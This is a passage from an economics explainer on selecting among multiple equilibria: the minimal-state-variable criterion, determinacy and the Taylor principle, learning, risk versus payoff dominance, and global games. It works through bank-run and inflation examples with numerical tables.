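McCallum (2002), in *Consistent Expectations, Rational Expectations, Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies, and Least-Squares Learnability*, solves a general version of this model by guessing the form of the answer. Nothing in the model except x(t) bears on today's price, so the natural guess is y(t) = k x(t) for some number k. Investors then expect next period's price to be 0.5k x(t). Putting this into the first equation gives k = 0.5ak + 1, so

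y(t) = x(t) / (1 − 0.5a).

This is the minimal state variable (MSV) solution, in which forecasts depend only on variables essential to the model. If a is 0.95, k is about 1.905, so a dividend one unit above normal raises the share price by that amount. One unit reflects the dividend itself, and the other 0.905 reflects the higher dividends that investors expect later.

Other solutions add a bubble b(t) to this price. The equation still holds as long as b(t) = a E[b(t+1)], so people must expect the bubble to be 1/a times as large next period. Investors pay for the bubble only because they expect to sell the share at a price that includes it. The table follows a bubble that starts at 1.

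| Periods ahead | Expected bubble if a = 0.95 | Expected bubble if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.053 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 13.0 | almost 0 |

When a is 0.95, the bubble has to grow by about 5.3% a period forever. If forecasts must stay bounded, the bubble must therefore be zero, which leaves only the MSV solution.

A value of 1.5 makes no sense for a share, since investors would have to value future money above present money. It can arise when y is total spending, because one household's spending is another's income and higher expected spending raises expected inflation, which lowers the real cost of borrowing. Then k is 4, and a bubble shrinks by a third each period. A bubble of any starting size stays bounded, and random shocks can add to it in every period, even if they come from a signal unrelated to the economy, so infinitely many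 bounded forecasts remain.

These forecasts can disagree about basic matters. One bounded solution for a = 1.5 is

y(t) = (y(t−1) − x(t−1)) / 1.5.

Suppose spending has been normal and x suddenly rises by 1. In the MSV solution, spending rises by 4 at once. In this other solution, it does not change at first, then falls by 0.67 in the next period. People's expectations are correct in both cases. *Models with Rational Expectations*, lecture notes by Whelan (2025), presents forward-looking and backward-looking solutions of the same equation as equally correct and chooses between them by the size of a.

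### Counting unstable roots

*The Solution of Linear Difference Models under Rational Expectations* (Blanchard and Kahn, 1980) gives a general form of this test for models with many variables. The test uses the model's roots, the factors by which departures from normal grow or shrink each period. A root is unstable if its size is above 1. The test also separates variables that the past has already fixed, such as the stock of machinery, from free variables that can jump today, such as a share price.

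Each free variable leaves one starting value open, and each unstable root fixes one, because any other value would make the solution explode. If there are as many unstable roots as free variables, the model normally has exactly one bounded solution, a property called determinacy. With too few unstable roots there are infinitely many bounded solutions, and with too many there is usually none. The share-price model has one free variable, y, and one root, 1/a. When a is 0.95, the root is 1.053, which is unstable, so the model is determinate. When a is 1.5, the root is 0.667, which is stable, so there are infinitely many bounded solutions.

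The equations of a determinate model can have more than one solution. When a is 0.95, the exploding bubble also solves them, and only the requirement that solutions stay bounded rules it out. *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (2026) therefore treats the root count as a selection criterion that economists apply to a model, not as proof that its equations have a single solution.

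The best-known use of the count is in monetary policy. The Taylor principle, named after the economist John Taylor, holds that a central bank should raise its interest rate by more than one percentage point for every point that inflation rises. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, shows what the principle does in a model with two equations. Lenders require an interest rate equal to a constant real return r plus expected inflation. The central bank sets the rate at r + φπ(t) + x(t), where π is inflation, φ is the strength of the bank's response, and x stands for everything else that affects policy. Since the two rates must be equal,

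E[π(t+1)] = φπ(t) + x(t).

Dividing by φ turns this into the share-price equation with a = 1/φ and with −x(t)/φ as the fundamental. The Taylor principle, φ > 1, is therefore equivalent to a < 1. A bubble in inflation grows by half each period if φ is 1.5 and shrinks by a third if φ is 2/3.

The same logic applies to larger models. *Hopf Bifurcation from new-Keynesian Taylor rule to Ramsey Optimal Policy* (2020) explains that inflation and the output gap (how far output is from its normal level) are both free in the standard New Keynesian model, so determinacy requires two unstable roots.

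Clarida, Galí and Gertler also used the principle in 2000 to explain how American inflation came under control. They estimated that the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates less than one-for-one with inflation until 1980 and more than one-for-one afterwards.

### Why inflation might explode anyway

Cochrane objects that the central bank in the model above responds to inflation in a way that produces more of it, whereas the principle is usually explained as higher interest rates cooling demand and bringing inflation down. In the model, if φ is 1.5 and inflation is one point too high, people expect it to be 1.5 points too high next period, then 2.25, and about 58 after ten periods. Economists then assume that inflation jumps to the only level from which this does not happen.

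There is a good reason to exclude exploding paths for share prices, because an investor who never sells an asset whose real value grows without limit gives up consumption for nothing. But an inflation bubble makes only money prices explode. In Cochrane's model people consume the same amount whatever happens to prices, so nobody on an exploding path has a reason to behave differently. Hyperinflations have also happened, so it is hard to dismiss exploding inflation as impossible.

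Paths that start below the bank's target are even harder to exclude. Interest rates cannot fall much below zero, so inflation on these paths leaves the neighbourhood of the target but stays bounded, settling at a second, lower level. Cochrane asks why, if people can reasonably expect 2% inflation, they cannot expect it to start at 1% and drift down towards zero.

Michael Woodford, a New Keynesian, suggested that a government could rule out hyperinflation by promising to tie its currency to a commodity if inflation went too high. Cochrane answers that ending an inflation does not rule it out. People could expect prices to accelerate until the government steps in and then level off, and they would be right throughout. To exclude the path, the government has to promise something that markets cannot accommodate, such as adopting a commodity standard, which requires a low interest rate, while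 also setting the very high rate that the Taylor rule prescribes. He calls this a threat to "blow up the economy" and doubts that anyone believes it. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2010) proposed a policy that limits the conflict to one period, but Cochrane replies that a government cannot set two interest rates at once even for one period.

Woodford also argued that an economy is unlikely to reach an exploding path, because people would have to change their expectations greatly. Cochrane grants that this has some appeal, but he thinks hyperinflation seems far-fetched because real central banks do not behave like the one in the model. If a bank were committed to the rule forever, he would expect hyperinflation. This reply is strong against the claim that the model itself determines inflation, but weaker against the claim that people used to stable prices will keep expecting them. That second claim,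 however, relies on people's experience and does not need the Taylor principle.

He adds that economists cannot tell from data whether a bank follows the principle. In the bounded solution, inflation is −x(t)/(φ − ρ), where ρ is the share of x that lasts into the next period. The interest rate is then r + ρπ(t), in which φ does not appear. If ρ is 0.5, an economist who compares interest rates with inflation will estimate a response of 0.5, whether φ is 1.5 or 3. The true φ describes how fast inflation would explode on paths the economy never takes. The estimates for the Federal Reserve therefore do not establish that the economy moved from indeterminacy to determinacy.

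### McCallum's case for leaving variables out

Bennett McCallum, who introduced the MSV criterion, selects solutions by the variables they include rather than by whether they are bounded. His 1981 paper *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* is the working paper behind his better-known 1983 article. It argues that extra solutions are not a defect peculiar to rational expectations, because people who forecast with a fixed formula based on past prices could also add an irrelevant term to it. McCallum would therefore keep only a minimal set of variables, meaning that removing any of them would leave no solution for some permitted values of the model's parameters.

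This is not always enough. Suppose yesterday's outcome matters as well:

y(t) = 0.5 E[y(t+1)] + 0.375 y(t−1) + x(t).

If yesterday's outcome enters the solution with a coefficient c, then c = 0.5c² + 0.375, so c is either 0.5 or 1.5. Both solutions use the same variables, so McCallum chooses between them by imagining that the model's weight on yesterday's outcome shrinks from 0.375 to zero. As it does, the solution that starts at 0.5 falls to zero, while the one that starts at 1.5 rises to 2. The MSV solution is therefore c = 0.5, since the other would leave people relying on a variable that has dropped out of the model.

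McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, argues that choosing solutions by their stability defeats one purpose of a model, which is to find out whether a policy would destabilise the economy, because it assumes from the start that the policy would not. The MSV criterion can select an explosive solution, and it still selects a single solution when there are infinitely many bounded ones.

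That single answer depends partly on how McCallum defines the criterion. After Froot and Obstfeld found a solution that used the same minimal variable nonlinearly, he explicitly required the solution to be linear. Backus (1985), in *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, had earlier argued that McCallum's technique closely resembles the usual stability conditions and fails to give a unique bounded solution where those conditions fail. McCallum later sought a firmer basis in the model's causal structure. *Causality, Structure, and the Uniqueness of Rational Expectations Equilibria* (McCallum, 2009) argues that once an economist has specified which variables the past determines, a natural continuity assumption leaves only one solution.

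McCallum distinguishes between using his criterion to identify the solution without a bubble and using it as a hypothesis that real markets follow that solution. Defending the hypothesis requires explaining why people would ignore a variable that everyone else is using. If other investors are paying for a bubble, an investor who leaves it out will forecast the price badly. Robert Lucas raised this difficulty in 1986, writing that the behavioural rationale for the criterion was unclear.

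### Whether people can learn the MSV solution

McCallum's answer was that people would learn it. Suppose they know the form of the rule but not its numbers, and believe that y(t) = m + k x(t). They then expect m + 0.5k x(t) for next period, and the model gives

y(t) = am + (1 + 0.5ak) x(t).

The reaction map for the average m has slope a, and the map for the coefficient k has slope 0.5a. E-stability requires both slopes to be below 1. When a is 0.95, the slopes are 0.95 and 0.475, so people can learn the MSV solution.

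When a is 1.5, the slope is 1.5 for the average and 0.75 for the coefficient, so people can learn that the coefficient is 4 but not that the average is zero. If they believe the average is 0.1, the actual average is 0.15. When they raise their estimate in response, the actual average rises further. The MSV solution is learnable at a = 1.5 only by people who already know the average and never reconsider it.

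McCallum (2003), in *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution is E-Stable*, rejects models like this one as badly formulated. Adding a constant of 1 to the equation makes the average of y equal to 1/(1 − a), which is 100 when a is 0.99 and −100 when a is 1.01. He considers it implausible that such a small change in a could have such a large effect, so he admits only values of a below 1. A second condition excludes similar jumps in the coefficient k. Under these two conditions, he proves that the MSV solution is always E-stable for a very wide class of linear models.

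The proof supports the criterion less than it seems to. In the share-price model with a positive a, boundedness leaves several solutions only if a is above 1, and McCallum's condition excludes those cases. In Cochrane's inflation equation, the condition would also exclude every central bank with φ below 1, and many economists describe the Federal Reserve before 1980 that way. According to Cochrane, McCallum elsewhere concluded that people cannot learn any of the solutions under such a bank, and that this is why the Taylor principle matters.

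Learning does not clearly exclude exploding inflation either. McCallum assumed that people observe the policy disturbance x, and found that they could learn the bounded solution but not the explosive ones. Cochrane assumed that they have to estimate x, and found the opposite. On an exploding path, people can see how fast inflation is growing and work out φ. On the bounded path, neither they nor economists can estimate φ from the data. Whether learning excludes exploding inflation therefore depends on how much a central bank reveals about its reasons.

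### When people forget why they were responding

Angeletos and Lian (2023), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, give a reason to choose the MSV solution even when a is above 1. A bounded bubble lasts because people expect those who come after them to keep responding to whatever started it. Angeletos and Lian suppose that knowledge of past events gradually fades from society, as older people leave without passing on everything they know.

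Take a = 1.5, and let a signal with no bearing on the economy start a bubble. Only people who know about the signal expect others to respond to it in the next period, so

response now = 1.5 × share who know of the signal × response next period.

The table shows the responses this requires if everyone remembers, and if 5% of those who know of the signal are lost each period.

| Periods since the signal | Share who still know of it | Response required with full memory | Response required with fading memory |
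|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.0003 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 21% | 0.000005 | about 26,000 |

The response dies away if memory is full, but if memory fades, it shrinks for eight periods, until fewer than two-thirds of people know of the signal, and then grows faster and faster. With fading memory, the only bounded response is therefore zero. A person who sees the signal today can reason that people in the distant future will not respond to it, that those just before them will therefore not respond either, and so on back to the present. Global games use similar reasoning, and small private errors have a similar effect there.

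Angeletos and Lian prove that the result holds however slowly memory fades, as long as it eventually fades completely. If some share of the population always remembered, bubbles could survive when a exceeded one divided by that share. For a = 1.5, more than two-thirds would have to remember forever for bubbles to survive. The result also holds if nobody forgets but people worry that others will.

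If yesterday's spending is common knowledge and no shock to fundamentals is hidden, bubbles can survive even when people forget the signal, because yesterday's spending already reflects the bubble. Angeletos and Lian show that the bubbles unravel if each person instead sees yesterday's figure with a small private error. They also unravel if everyone sees past spending perfectly but later generations do not learn of one tiny shock to fundamentals. Those generations cannot tell exactly how much of yesterday's spending to respond to, and again only the MSV solution survives, with the tiny shock added. The result therefore depends on which small imperfection the modeller adds, although some imperfection of this kind is more realistic than none.

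The argument also leaves part of Cochrane's critique unanswered. It still requires forecasts to be bounded, so a central bank must convince people that it would stop an explosive path. It does not apply when prices are perfectly flexible, as in his simplest model. The solution it selects can also be strange. When a is 1.5, the MSV coefficient is 4 if half of x lasts into the next period but −20 if 70% does, so a more persistent boost to spending would reduce spending.

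In lecture slides on the article, Bassetto (2024) observes that determinacy always rests on expectations about events far in the future, and asks whether people would understand or believe strategies that reach so far ahead. Other economists have continued to revise the Taylor principle. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes how each change to the model has changed the condition for determinacy. Barthélemy and Marx (2019) found that when policy switches between regimes, satisfying the principle in each regime is neither necessary nor sufficient for determinacy. Meyer-Gohde and Tzaawa-Krenzler (2026) found that the principle is necessary if inflation cannot raise output in the long run, and that no policy response to output can replace it. Their result and Angeletos and Lian's can both be correct, because determinacy depends on what the model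 assumes about people's information.

The criterion doesn't help the depositors choose between 0.1 and 0.9, because each forecast is a constant and so contains no bubble or unneeded variable to remove. Angeletos and Lian likewise say that their method can establish a unique solution near a given steady state but cannot select between two steady states. They also suspect that a bank run is easier to coordinate than a bubble, because depositors have to agree only with one another and not with an endless series of successors.

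## Selection by payoffs: the better outcome or the safer one

Depositors earn more when they all expect calm than when they all expect a run, and a selection criterion can use that difference. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) wanted a theory for selecting one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's actions and payoffs, not its history. They compared equilibria in two ways. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player earns more in it than in the alternative. It is risk dominant if it is safer to play when players are unsure which equilibrium the others will play.

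### Two depositors

Suppose a bank has two depositors, who decide at the same time whether to leave their money in. The table shows what a depositor earns.

| | Other depositor stays | Other depositor withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 3 | 3 |

Both staying and both withdrawing are Nash equilibria. Both staying is payoff dominant, because each depositor then earns 4 instead of 3.

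Suppose a depositor thinks the other will stay with probability q. Staying earns 4q on average and withdrawing earns 3, so staying is better only if q is above 3/4. A depositor who thinks the other is equally likely to stay or withdraw expects only 2 from staying and therefore withdraws, so the equilibrium in which both withdraw is risk dominant.

The reaction map gives the same result. A depositor who puts the chance of a withdrawal below 1/4 stays, and one who puts it above 1/4 withdraws. Repeated revision therefore takes any starting guess below 1/4 to a forecast of 0 and any guess above 1/4 to a forecast of 1, so the pessimistic forecast's basin of attraction is three times as wide as the optimistic one's.

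Harsanyi and Selten measured risk by what players lose if they abandon an equilibrium alone. A depositor loses 4 − 3 = 1 by withdrawing when the other stays, and 3 − 0 = 3 by staying when the other withdraws. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. That product is 1 × 1 = 1 when both stay and 3 × 3 = 9 when both withdraw, so withdrawing is risk dominant.

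The product matters when the depositors have different stakes. If one of them would earn 10 when both stay, the product for staying rises to 7 × 1 = 7, which is still below 9. If that depositor would earn 13, the product rises to 10 × 1 = 10 and staying becomes risk dominant. The second depositor's payoffs have not changed, but they now have more reason to expect the first to stay.

Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains that this formula follows from four simple requirements. One is that the comparison should depend only on which action is best against each belief about the other player. Payoff dominance violates this requirement. Suppose the government pays each depositor 2 whenever the other one withdraws. Staying then earns 4 or 2, and withdrawing earns 3 or 5. Staying is still best only if q is above 3/4, so the reaction map is the same as before. But two depositors who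 both withdraw now earn 5 each, which makes withdrawing payoff dominant as well.

Staying is riskier in larger groups. Suppose staying earns 4 only if every depositor stays, and withdrawing earns 1. Harsanyi and Selten's method assumes that each depositor considers the others equally likely to have any level of confidence that the rest will stay. A depositor stays if that confidence exceeds 1/4, so each expects any other to stay with probability 3/4. With five depositors, the chance that the other four all stay is 0.32, which is above the 1/4 needed to make staying worthwhile. With six, the chance falls to 0.24, which is too low. Van Damme notes that a criterion based on small private errors about payoffs has a different threshold, and in this example staying is selected only if there are at most three depositors. The meaning of "safer" is therefore less clear with more than two players.

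### Shared interest and promises

When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance. Both depositors can see that they would be better off if both stayed, and each knows that the other sees this too. It would be odd for two rational people to settle on an outcome they both dislike when a better one needs only mutual trust. If they had any doubt, they could talk beforehand and promise to stay.

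Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise may carry no information. His argument needs a slightly different game, in which withdrawing earns 3 if the other depositor stays but only 2 if both withdraw. A depositor who plans to stay wants the other to stay, and so does one who plans to withdraw, because that raises their payoff from 2 to 3. Both therefore have a reason to promise to stay, so the promise doesn't reveal what a depositor plans to do.

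The argument is weaker in the original game, where a depositor who withdraws earns 3 whatever the other depositor does and so gains nothing by lying. Even a slight preference for honesty would make the promise believable.

A promise to stay can also be credible in Aumann's version if enough people care about honesty. There, staying is worthwhile if the other depositor stays with probability above 2/3. Suppose a depositor initially gives the other a 1/2 chance of staying, and everyone who plans to stay says so. If fewer than half of those who plan to withdraw would falsely promise to stay, hearing the promise raises that chance above 2/3. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), an experimental test of Aumann's conjecture, reports that the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin agree with the conjecture's logic but suspect that talk would still lead people to the better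 outcome.

Harsanyi and Selten accepted that free communication might not be enough for players to choose the better outcome. They concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to include it in the definition. This is a large concession, because it means players choose the better outcome only if the theory already assumes they will. In 1995 Harsanyi went further and proposed a new theory that compares equilibria by risk alone.

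Payoff dominance can also undermine itself when there are more than two players. In an example adapted from van Damme, an investor can keep some money or entrust it to two business partners. If the investor keeps it, all three people earn 1 each. If the partners receive it, they can work together in two ways. One earns all three people 2 each, and the other earns the partners 3 each and the investor nothing. If the partners fail to coordinate, everyone gets nothing.

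All three people prefer earning 2 each to earning 1 each, and neither partner could gain by being the only one to depart from the plan that gives everyone 2. But once the investor has handed over the money, both partners can do better by switching together. An investor who expects them to do so will keep the money. Applying payoff dominance to the two partners therefore rules out the outcome it selects when applied to all three people.

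### Counting mistakes

Models in which people hardly reason at all support risk dominance. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations in which successful actions spread while a few people keep switching actions at random. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium. Young calls this equilibrium stochastically stable, and in games with two players and two actions it is the risk-dominant one.

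A small example shows why. Every year ten new depositors arrive, pair up at random and play the original game. They know how many of last year's ten stayed, and they choose the action that would be best if this year's group behaved the same way. They therefore stay if at least eight of last year's ten did. Each also has a small chance, ε, of choosing the wrong action.

If everyone plans to stay, three mistakes in one year are enough to make the next group withdraw, but if everyone plans to withdraw, it takes eight mistakes to make the next group stay. When ε is small, the yearly chance of three mistakes is about 120ε³ and the chance of eight is about 45ε⁸. Both chances fall as mistakes become rarer, but the chance of eight falls far faster.

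| Chance of a mistake | Average wait before staying gives way to withdrawing | Average wait before withdrawing gives way to staying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 years | 2.7 million years |
| 5% | 87 years | 620 million years |
| 1% | 8,800 years | 230 trillion years |

Even with a 10% mistake rate, depositors plan to stay in fewer than one year out of 100,000. They never compare the two outcomes or worry about risk. They end up at the safer one because it takes fewer mistakes to reach it than to leave it.

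The result depends on mistakes being equally common in good times and bad. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes a proof by Bergin and Lipman that any outcome that is stable without mistakes can be selected under suitable mistake rates. Suppose depositors make mistakes 10% of the time when they plan to withdraw but only 0.1% of the time when they plan to stay, perhaps because contented people experiment less. They would then plan to stay in about three-quarters of years. This argument for risk dominance therefore needs evidence about how people make mistakes. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that if mistakes are equally likely everywhere, the result holds for any network of interactions.

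### How long the wait can be

The table also shows that a switch can take too long to matter in practice, and the wait grows with the number of people. If 100 depositors arrive each year instead of ten, it takes 26 mistakes in one year to turn staying into withdrawing. At a 5% mistake rate, this happens about once in 370 billion years. A town that begins calm will in practice remain calm, even though in theory it spends almost all its time in panic.

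Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what happens in large populations where anyone may meet anyone else. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* similarly found that the time a population takes to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with its size, even in games with very simple payoffs.

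Ellison found that evolutionary forces are much more plausible when people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose 100 permanent depositors live around a lake, and each responds only to what the neighbours on either side did last year. Depositors stay only if they are at least 3/4 sure that a neighbour will stay too, so one withdrawal next door is enough to make them withdraw. If two neighbours withdraw by mistake in the same year, they keep each other withdrawing, and the panic spreads by one house in each direction every year until it reaches everyone, within 49 years. With a 5% mistake rate, two neighbours make this mistake together about every five years. If a group of depositors stays by mistake during a panic, those at each end see a neighbour withdraw and do the same, so the group shrinks until nobody is left in it.

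Change is also faster when a population can settle at a stable point along the way. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, compares an outcome's "radius", roughly the number of mistakes it takes to leave it, with the number it takes to reach it from elsewhere, corrected for any stable stopping points on the route. In a group of ten where each member has a 5% chance of making a mistake each year, a change that requires four mistakes in the same year takes about 970 years on average. If the group can stop halfway, so that each step requires only two mistakes, the whole change takes about 23 years.

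The case for risk dominance is therefore strongest for small groups and for people who watch their neighbours. It is weak for a national bank whose depositors all follow the same news, unless they are very unsure of one another and have no history to rely on.

### Pessimistic forecasts that nobody wants

A crowd can settle on a pessimistic forecast even though everyone in it would prefer the optimistic one. In the game with two depositors, risk dominance selects the forecast that the other depositor will certainly withdraw. Each depositor therefore withdraws, which makes the forecast correct. Neither has made an error that better data or clearer thinking would correct, yet each earns 3 when both could have earned 4.

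The two criteria do not always conflict. At the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the forecast of 0.1 is payoff dominant if depositors earn more when runs are rarer. Harsanyi and Selten's formula does not apply directly, because f alone does not specify the depositors' payoffs. But the basin of 0.1 is wider than the basin of 0.9, which suggests that 0.1 is also the safer forecast. If the threshold were 0.25 instead of 0.6, the basin of 0.9 would be wider, and nervous depositors could well end up at 0.9.

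The choice of criterion also affects what a government should do about a town already in a panic. If risk dominance determines the outcome, the government could either raise the reward when both depositors stay from 4 to anything above 6, or guarantee more than 2 to a depositor who stays alone. In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) assume instead that people keep to the equilibrium they have inherited for as long as it remains an equilibrium. No reward for staying together is then large enough, because a depositor who expects the other to withdraw does not expect to collect it. A guarantee of more than 3 to a depositor who stays alone works under either assumption, because withdrawing is then no longer the best response to a withdrawal.

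## Selection by private information: global games and the effect of a public forecast

Depositors who know exactly how strong their bank is may be able to justify either staying or withdrawing. If each has only a private estimate of its strength, even a very accurate one, they can sometimes deduce a single outcome. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, called a situation a global game when the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities and each player observes the draw with a small private error.

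### A bank of uncertain strength

Suppose a bank has many depositors and fails if the share who withdraw exceeds its strength, s. Withdrawing costs c, perhaps a penalty for closing an account early, and gains the depositor 1 if the bank fails, because they have rescued their money. Staying earns 0, so a depositor withdraws if they think the chance of failure is above c. Economists call this a regime-change game. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, describe its use for currency crises, where the withdrawals are speculators' sales of a currency and s is the central bank's ability to defend it.

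Suppose everyone knows s. A bank with s below 0 fails even if nobody withdraws, and a bank with s of 1 or more survives even if everybody does. When s is between 0 and 1, the bank fails if all depositors expect it to fail and survives if they all expect it to survive.

Now suppose that each depositor has a private estimate of s and no other information about it. They withdraw if their estimate is below some cut-off. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know whether their own error made the bank look stronger or weaker than it is, so they can't tell whether their estimate is high or low compared with other people's. They therefore treat the share of the others who have lower estimates and will withdraw as uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that 10% is as likely as 50% or 90%.

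The chance that such a share exceeds s is 1 − s. With tiny errors, the depositor's estimate is almost exactly s, so they are indifferent between staying and withdrawing when 1 − s = c. The threshold is therefore

s* = 1 − c.

If c is 0.4, banks with a strength below 0.6 fail and stronger ones survive.

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) show that the same shortcut works in a wide class of games with two actions. A player estimates the fundamentals, assumes that the share of other players who act is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, and chooses the best action on that basis. Players who do this choose the same action they would have chosen after unlimited reasoning.

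### Reasoning inwards from the extreme cases

The depositors' full reasoning starts with banks so weak or so strong that other people's behaviour doesn't matter. The steps below follow the method in *Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos, 2004), with c set to 0.4 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

1. Even if nobody else withdraws, a depositor whose estimate is below 0.025 thinks there is more than a 40% chance that s is below 0, and withdraws.
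2. If s is below 0.135, more than 13.5% of depositors have estimates that low. Their withdrawals alone bring the bank down.
3. Everyone can work this out. A depositor whose estimate is below 0.161 thinks there is more than a 40% chance that s is below 0.135, and so also withdraws.
4. These withdrawals bring down every bank with a strength below 0.234.

The same argument runs downwards from banks that nobody can bring down.

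| Round of reasoning | Banks weaker than this must fail | Banks stronger than this must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.829 |
| 5 | 0.415 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.634 |
| 20 | 0.594 | 0.603 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, this kind of elimination stopped at 0.1 and 0.9. Here the two bounds meet, because private errors connect each bank to slightly weaker and stronger ones. A depositor with an estimate of 0.5 is almost certain that s is not below 0. But they know that some others have lower estimates, that those people worry about others with even lower estimates, and so on down to people who would withdraw whatever anyone else did.

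### Two depositors and risk dominance

Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, this reasoning leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. Harsanyi and Selten had proposed risk dominance as a principle for choosing between equilibria, whereas here players arrive at the risk-dominant equilibrium by reasoning from their information.

One of their examples can be retold with two depositors. Withdrawing earns 0. Staying earns v if the other depositor stays and v − 1 if the other withdraws. If both know that v is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to stay and also for both to withdraw. If they instead observe v with private errors, each stays when their estimate of v is above a cut-off. A depositor whose estimate is at the cut-off thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other is equally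 likely to stay or withdraw. Staying then earns v − 1/2 on average, so the cut-off is 1/2. Staying is also risk dominant exactly when v is above 1/2.

Tiny errors matter even when v is 0.4 and both depositors know it almost exactly. Each is nearly certain that v is positive, but the errors prevent anything close to common knowledge of it. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. A depositor with an estimate of 0.4 is 99% sure that the other's estimate is above 0.367. A depositor with an estimate of 0.367 can be 99% sure only that the other's is above 0.334. After thirteen such steps the figure is below 0, where withdrawing is best whatever the other depositor does.

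The single outcome may also be a bad one. When v is between 0 and 1/2, both depositors withdraw, even though both would be better off if both stayed.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to games with strategic complementarities and any number of players and actions. As the errors vanish, elimination still leaves one outcome, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors' distribution. Morris and Shin mention a currency crisis with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information.

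### What a single threshold can predict

A theory with a single threshold can predict the effect of a policy. If the cost of withdrawing rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so banks with strengths between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer fail. With several equilibria and no way to choose between them, an economist can't say whether the higher cost would save those banks.

Morris and Shin's original application (1998) was to speculators who attack a fixed exchange rate. When the speculators have accurate information, an extra line of credit for the government makes an attack less likely only by changing what speculators expect one another to do. In a related model of corporate debt, Morris and Shin found that collateral can make a loan less valuable. Lenders must decide whether to extend a loan that pays 1 if a project succeeds, and the project fails if too many refuse. Collateral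 reduces the loss from a failure but also makes refusing more attractive, which makes failure more likely. In their numerical example, the loan is worth 0.5 without collateral and 0.22 with collateral worth 0.2.

### When someone publishes a forecast

So far, all the depositors' information has been private. Suppose a newspaper now publishes its own estimate of s, and everyone reads it and knows that everyone else does too. A published chance of failure has a similar effect if readers can infer from it what the newspaper believes about s.

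Economists measure the accuracy of an estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let a be the precision of each private estimate and b the precision of the published one. In the regime-change game with normally distributed errors, there is only one equilibrium for every possible published estimate if and only if

b ≤ √(2π) × √a, or about 2.5√a.

If private precision is 4, meaning a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound on public precision is about 5.

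The bound comes from the equation for the threshold. If the newspaper publishes the estimate z, the threshold s* must satisfy

Φ⁻¹(s*) − (b/√a)s* = √(1 + b/a) Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − (b/√a)z.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts the share of a normal distribution below a point into that point's distance from the average in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25. It is flattest at 0.5, where its slope is √(2π). If b/√a is below √(2π), the left-hand side always rises with s* and can equal the right-hand side only once. If b/√a is larger, the left-hand side rises, falls and rises again, so up to three thresholds can solve the equation.

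The next table solves it for a private precision of 4 and c at 0.4.

| Published estimate of s | Threshold if public precision is 4 | Threshold if public precision is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.03, 0.30 or 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.01, 0.51 or 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.00, 0.72 or 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

If the newspaper publishes an estimate of 0.6 with a precision of 10, depositors may settle on a threshold of 0.01, at which almost every bank survives, or one of 0.99, at which almost every bank fails. The estimate is precise enough to make both outcomes possible again, but it does not determine which one occurs. Reasoning inwards from the extremes stops at these two thresholds, so it cannot rule out either. At this precision, only estimates below 0.45 or above 0.74 leave a single outcome.

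A precise public estimate has this effect because it helps depositors predict one another. In the calm outcome, a depositor withdraws only if their private estimate is exceptionally bad. Someone with an estimate that bad can infer from the public estimate that most people's estimates are better and that few others will withdraw. They no longer consider every share of withdrawals equally likely, the belief that produced the single threshold. In the panic, a depositor at the cut-off has an exceptionally good estimate and expects most others to withdraw.

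The first column of thresholds shows that publication matters even when there is only one equilibrium. Raising the published estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 0.86 to 0.42. Depositors use the estimate to judge both the bank and what other depositors will do, so it can reasonably influence them more than its accuracy alone would justify.

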